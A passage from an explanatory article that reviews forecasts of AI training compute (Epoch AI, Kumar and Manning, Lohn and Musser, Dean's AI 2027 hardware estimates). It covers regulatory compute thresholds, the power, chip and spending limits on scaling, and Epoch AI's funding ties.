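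A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a top-down forecast by projecting the size of the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and the number near the frontier. In its central scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6x a year, and a single cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The researchers lowered their initial assumptions about investment after finding that the training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

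| Source | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and Manning, count | April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, forecast | Start of 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals. The ends of Epoch's ranges come from a conservative scenario, in which spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and an aggressive one, in which it reaches $1 trillion.

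The forecasts agree fairly well. Epoch's central figures roughly double every year. At that rate, about 120 models would be above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, which is well inside Kumar and Manning's interval. But both teams used the same database, so any gap in it affects both forecasts. The database has limited coverage of models far below the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met its criteria for a notable model. As frontier models use more compute, 10^25 FLOP will fall far below the frontier, and the forecasts will miss more of the models above that threshold.

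A count of models is also different from a count of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules don't apply to models available only in China, for example, and may not cover image and video generators. The forecasts could also be too low, because a company that modifies someone else's model could take on duties of its own, and neither forecast counts modified versions separately. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the developer made R1 by further training V3.

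Even the conservative scenario has dozens of models above 10^26 by 2030. A regulator can hire enough staff to deal with them, raise the threshold, or define it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested the last option with a rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. In their median forecast, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, with an interval of 6 to 35. But a new model could fall outside the rule despite being as capable as one that regulators had thought worth checking two years earlier. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold.

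### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Algorithmic progress is a large part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. At 3x a year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^25 about two years later (between 15 months and a little over three years across the full range). The developer of that later model would have no obligations under a 10^26 rule, although the model would be as capable as those the rule was meant to cover.

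Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Techniques such as fine-tuning can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Newer "reasoning" models also perform better when they use more compute on each answer, and this doesn't count as training compute.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, but reply that Hooker misjudged what a threshold is for. They think a threshold should be an "initial filter" that picks out models worth examining, and that tests of what those models can do should then determine which safeguards they need. They think both the executive order and the AI Act mostly work this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that it should not decide whether a developer may go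 ahead.

Their reasons for using compute as the filter are mainly practical. A developer can work out a model's training compute cheaply, and can estimate it before training starts. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing any trade secrets. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold generally makes the model worse, which discourages evasion. The threshold also spares small companies, because large amounts of compute are expensive. Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk more directly, but they require a finished or nearly finished model. The number of users can't be known until after a model's release.

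This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. After a false alarm, the developer has to do some paperwork and a round of testing, and the regulator can then leave the model alone. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about obsolescence, because a filter misses dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler propose updating the thresholds and adding other criteria, such as the number of users.

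They admit that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the growing number of models, and of smaller companies able to train them, is a reason to raise it. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would give a regulator about twice as many models to examine by the end of 2028.

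## Forecasts built on the trend and the case against extrapolating it

Officials setting a threshold need to know roughly how large today's models are. But forecasters depend on the growth rate, and an error in that rate compounds every year.

### An early limit that moved

In January 2022, a month before Sevilla's paper came out, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser published *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* They used OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute to project the cost of training the largest model at Google's cloud prices. On that trend, the cost would pass the $13 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson in May 2023, and the entire GDP of the United States in June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, since by December 2025 training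 a single model would take every graphics chip in every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date.

They were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last long, but a slower one can last much longer. They estimated that GPT-3 cost $1.65 million to train, a deliberately low figure, and that cost would have to double about 24 times to reach US GDP. Counting from GPT-3's release in May 2020, it would do so in early 2027 if it doubled every 3.4 months, in 2032 if it doubled every six months, and in 2040 if it doubled every ten months, the rate that the 2022 paper found for large-scale models. When Sevilla's group announced the paper online, they told forecasters to double the timelines in any analysis that had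 relied on OpenAI's figure.

Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend less on compute, so they advised governments to invest in training and recruiting researchers rather than in outspending rivals on computing power. But companies kept buying compute, and GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3.

Epoch AI soon made its own long-range projection. *Projecting compute trends* estimated that six-month doubling could last another 8, 12 or 18 years before growth fell back to the pace of Moore's law, and gave the shortest period a weight of 75 percent. It then compared the projected compute with forecaster Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", her 2020 estimates of how much compute it might take to train an AI that transforms society. The largest training run would pass the median anchor, about 10^34 FLOP, in 2046, with an interval from 2039 to 2060. Epoch used its measured trend in place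 of Cotra's separate forecasts of hardware prices and spending. It presented the result as a projection of past growth rather than a prediction.

### What a 2030 training run would need

If training compute grows 4x a year for six years from Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, it will reach 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines four constraints that might make a training run that large impossible.

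| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the delay as data passes through a model's layers and between chips. Developers can partly offset it by processing more data at once, but beyond a certain point this helps little.

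Epoch concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit larger runs before any other constraint did. It estimated the power needed by starting from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 chips drawing about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

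Epoch projected that American data centres would have a supply of 90 gigawatts in 2030, including 30 for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would control a third of the AI capacity and could put 80 percent of its share into one run, or about 8 gigawatts. That is a thin margin for a calculation with so many guesses. If the company controlled a fifth of the AI capacity instead, it would have less than 5 gigawatts for the run.

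The researchers left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, goes further and argues that growth will probably continue. It also defends extrapolation, arguing that forecasters should look at how a quantity has grown, investigate why, and assume the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. Epoch thought the most credible reasons for a change were a loss of confidence among investors, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research, which could speed up growth.

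Extrapolating the trend is a sensible starting point, but the case for continued investment is partly circular. Epoch expects AI to improve because companies will keep buying compute, and expects companies to keep buying compute because AI will improve. This loop can continue for years, as it has so far, but a shortfall in either spending or progress would weaken the other.

### How much of AI 2027 comes from Epoch

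*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI surpasses human researchers during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the hardware behind it. Dean took one growth rate from Epoch, a 1.35x annual improvement in chip efficiency, and compared it with Nvidia's plans. The paper also checked estimates of how many chips the large technology companies owned against the ranges in Epoch's 2030 study.

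Most of the other inputs are Dean's own. They include 1.65x annual growth in chip production, based on reports about manufacturers, and the assumption that the leading company uses about 40 percent of its compute for training until 2027. Dean called the section on how companies use their compute "a best guess not an informed forecast". The scenario's most dramatic number, a 2,000-fold speed-up of AI research by the end of 2027, comes from its assumptions about automated research, not from the growth rate of training compute.

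The hardware forecast has held up well. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. Dean also projected a training run of 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4×10^27 by February 2026, but the largest known run as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26. Dean seems to have overestimated how much of the world's AI compute would go into a single model, although companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it.

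### Testing the growth rate

In its 2024 update, Epoch AI checked its growth rate of 4x to 5x a year by starting from GPT-3, at 3×10^23 FLOP, and predicting the training compute of later models. The predictions for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were close to Epoch's estimates, but Epoch had fitted that rate to data that included the later models. Using only data from before GPT-3, it got 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. The table extends both calculations to 2026.

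| Date | Predicted at 4x to 5x | Predicted at 3.2x to 6.9x | Largest known run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 | 8×10^24 to 7×10^25 | GPT-4, 2×10^25 |
| December 2023 | 4×10^25 to 8×10^25 | 2×10^25 to 3×10^26 | Gemini Ultra, 5×10^25 |
| July 2025 | 4×10^26 to 1×10^27 | 1×10^26 to 6×10^27 | Grok 4, 5×10^26 |
| Mid-2026 | 1×10^27 to 5×10^27 | 4×10^26 to 4×10^28 | Grok 4, 5×10^26 |

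The range projected from the older growth rates includes the correct value every time, but only because it is so wide. By 2026 its upper end is about 100 times its lower end. A forecaster in 2020 could have known that training compute would grow enormously, but not whether to plan for one power station or dozens.

A forecast made in advance is a fairer test. In May 2024, when the largest model was Gemini Ultra, Epoch recommended a baseline of 4x to 5x growth a year. At that rate, the largest model would use between 4.5×10^26 and 6.4×10^26 FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, so the forecast was almost exactly right. Epoch's 2022 projection was too low. It put the largest run of 2025 at 8×10^25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4×10^26, and Grok 4 used more than three times the upper bound.

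The 2024 baseline implied a training run three to six times the size of Grok 4 by mid-2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run at that point. Epoch has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so this could mean that training runs stopped growing, or that developers stopped giving enough detail for anyone to estimate them. For now, the growth rate of 5x a year is much better supported for the years up to 2025 than for 2026.

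### Money, chips and time

Epoch AI has raised Lohn and Musser's objection in a new form. In May 2026 it estimated that OpenAI's total compute had grown about 4x a year, while the world's had roughly tripled in 2025. A company can grow faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch put OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and their combined compute grows 4x a year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years.

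After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and companies would have to more than double it annually to sustain 4x growth. Epoch thought this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth, and wrote that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

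The same arithmetic applies to a single training run. According to Epoch AI, a frontier run used about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. If the compute used in a frontier run grows 5x a year and world capacity grows 2.5x, that share doubles every year. It would reach 100 percent in a little over five years, or in just under seven years if it started at 1 percent.

That calculation assumes that all the growth comes from using more of the world's chips at once, but longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier runs had increased 1.4x a year since 2020, and expected it to reach a practical limit of about nine months in 2027, give or take two years. Instead of training for longer than that, a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and algorithms. Once runs stop getting longer,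 compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x unless developers add chips faster.

These limits need not stop growth suddenly. Even with flat spending, companies would add chips every year, and the chips would keep improving. The limits are a strong argument against extending the trend line to 2035 or 2046 and a weaker one against forecasts for 2030, although by then a single training run would use nearly all existing capacity.

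### Compute that training figures miss

Until 2024, developers spent most of a language model's training compute on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. They have since shifted towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also spend more compute on running the finished model (inference).

Extrapolating OpenAI's past training compute would have given the wrong forecast for GPT-5. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explained that new reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth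 of the pre-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

Epoch expected this to be temporary. Developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and then total training compute would have to grow again. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch also argued that inference was unlikely to crowd out training, since training a model and running it over its lifetime would probably take similar amounts of compute.

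Those replies are reasonable, but according to a footnote in the GPT-5 analysis, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At 5x a year, compute would have grown by a factor of about 56 over that period. The trend describes the largest models, which were no longer reliably the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was larger than most of its rivals but did not clearly outperform them.

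Final training runs also use a small part of companies' compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that the industry as a whole divides its compute roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. Forecasts of electricity or chip demand should therefore start from total capacity.

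### From compute to what AI can do

Even a perfect forecast of compute would not establish what the resulting models can do. Epoch acknowledged this in *AI in 2030*. Its method works for tasks on which models have already started to improve, but it can't give a date for AI that matches people at every cognitive task, so Epoch presented its predictions as a minimum.

AI's abilities have still kept improving. According to Epoch AI, models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 private questions in FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of research-level mathematics problems, by January 2026. Epoch's index of model capabilities, which combines scores from many tests, also showed a possible acceleration from about April 2024.

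This is evidence against the view that AI had stopped improving, but it doesn't confirm the training-compute trend. Most of the best models up to September 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so much of the improvement probably came from reinforcement learning, inference and better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Someone who tracked only these models' training compute would have underestimated the improvement.

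The effect on society is even harder to predict from compute. Epoch expected desk-based research to benefit well before research that needs laboratories or clinical trials, and noted that any drug approved by 2030 was probably already in development. Some economic effects have come quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That shows how much customers will pay for AI, but it is weak evidence of how fast hospitals or regulators will change.

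### Shared data and Epoch's ties

Several of these forecasts agree partly because they share inputs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, draws heavily on Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, which took its growth rate for chip efficiency from Epoch. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch that the group had used Epoch's index of AI capabilities to set the rate of software progress in its next forecasting model. An error in Epoch's estimates would pass into all of these forecasts, and their agreement would make it harder to notice.

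Evidence from outside the database is a more useful check. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it used had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Adjusted for better chips, these figures suggest that OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year, close to Epoch's trend. However, this estimate covers the company's total compute, not the compute used to train a single model, and it relies on Epoch's own adjustment.

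Epoch also has ties to the people who use its forecasts. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists grants from Coefficient Giving of about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving uses Epoch's numbers in its analysis of AI timelines. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the EU's AI Office and the UK's DSIT have also paid Epoch for work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* McKinsey listed as a source alongside Epoch, gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark. In January 2026 Epoch's four-person board included Cotra and Tom Davidson, who also forecasts AI progress.

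Epoch's policy is to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and to consider whether it will have full editorial control before it takes on a project. It lists donations of $70,000 or more but may leave out contracts under $30,000. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it gains financially if the industry grows as its forecasts suggest. There is no sign that these ties have changed Epoch's figures, and its warning that compute growth is unsustainable was inconvenient for its clients. Outsiders can check much of the work because Epoch publishes its database, but they can't check its estimates for closed models. Some of the companies that hold the missing figures are Epoch's clients.
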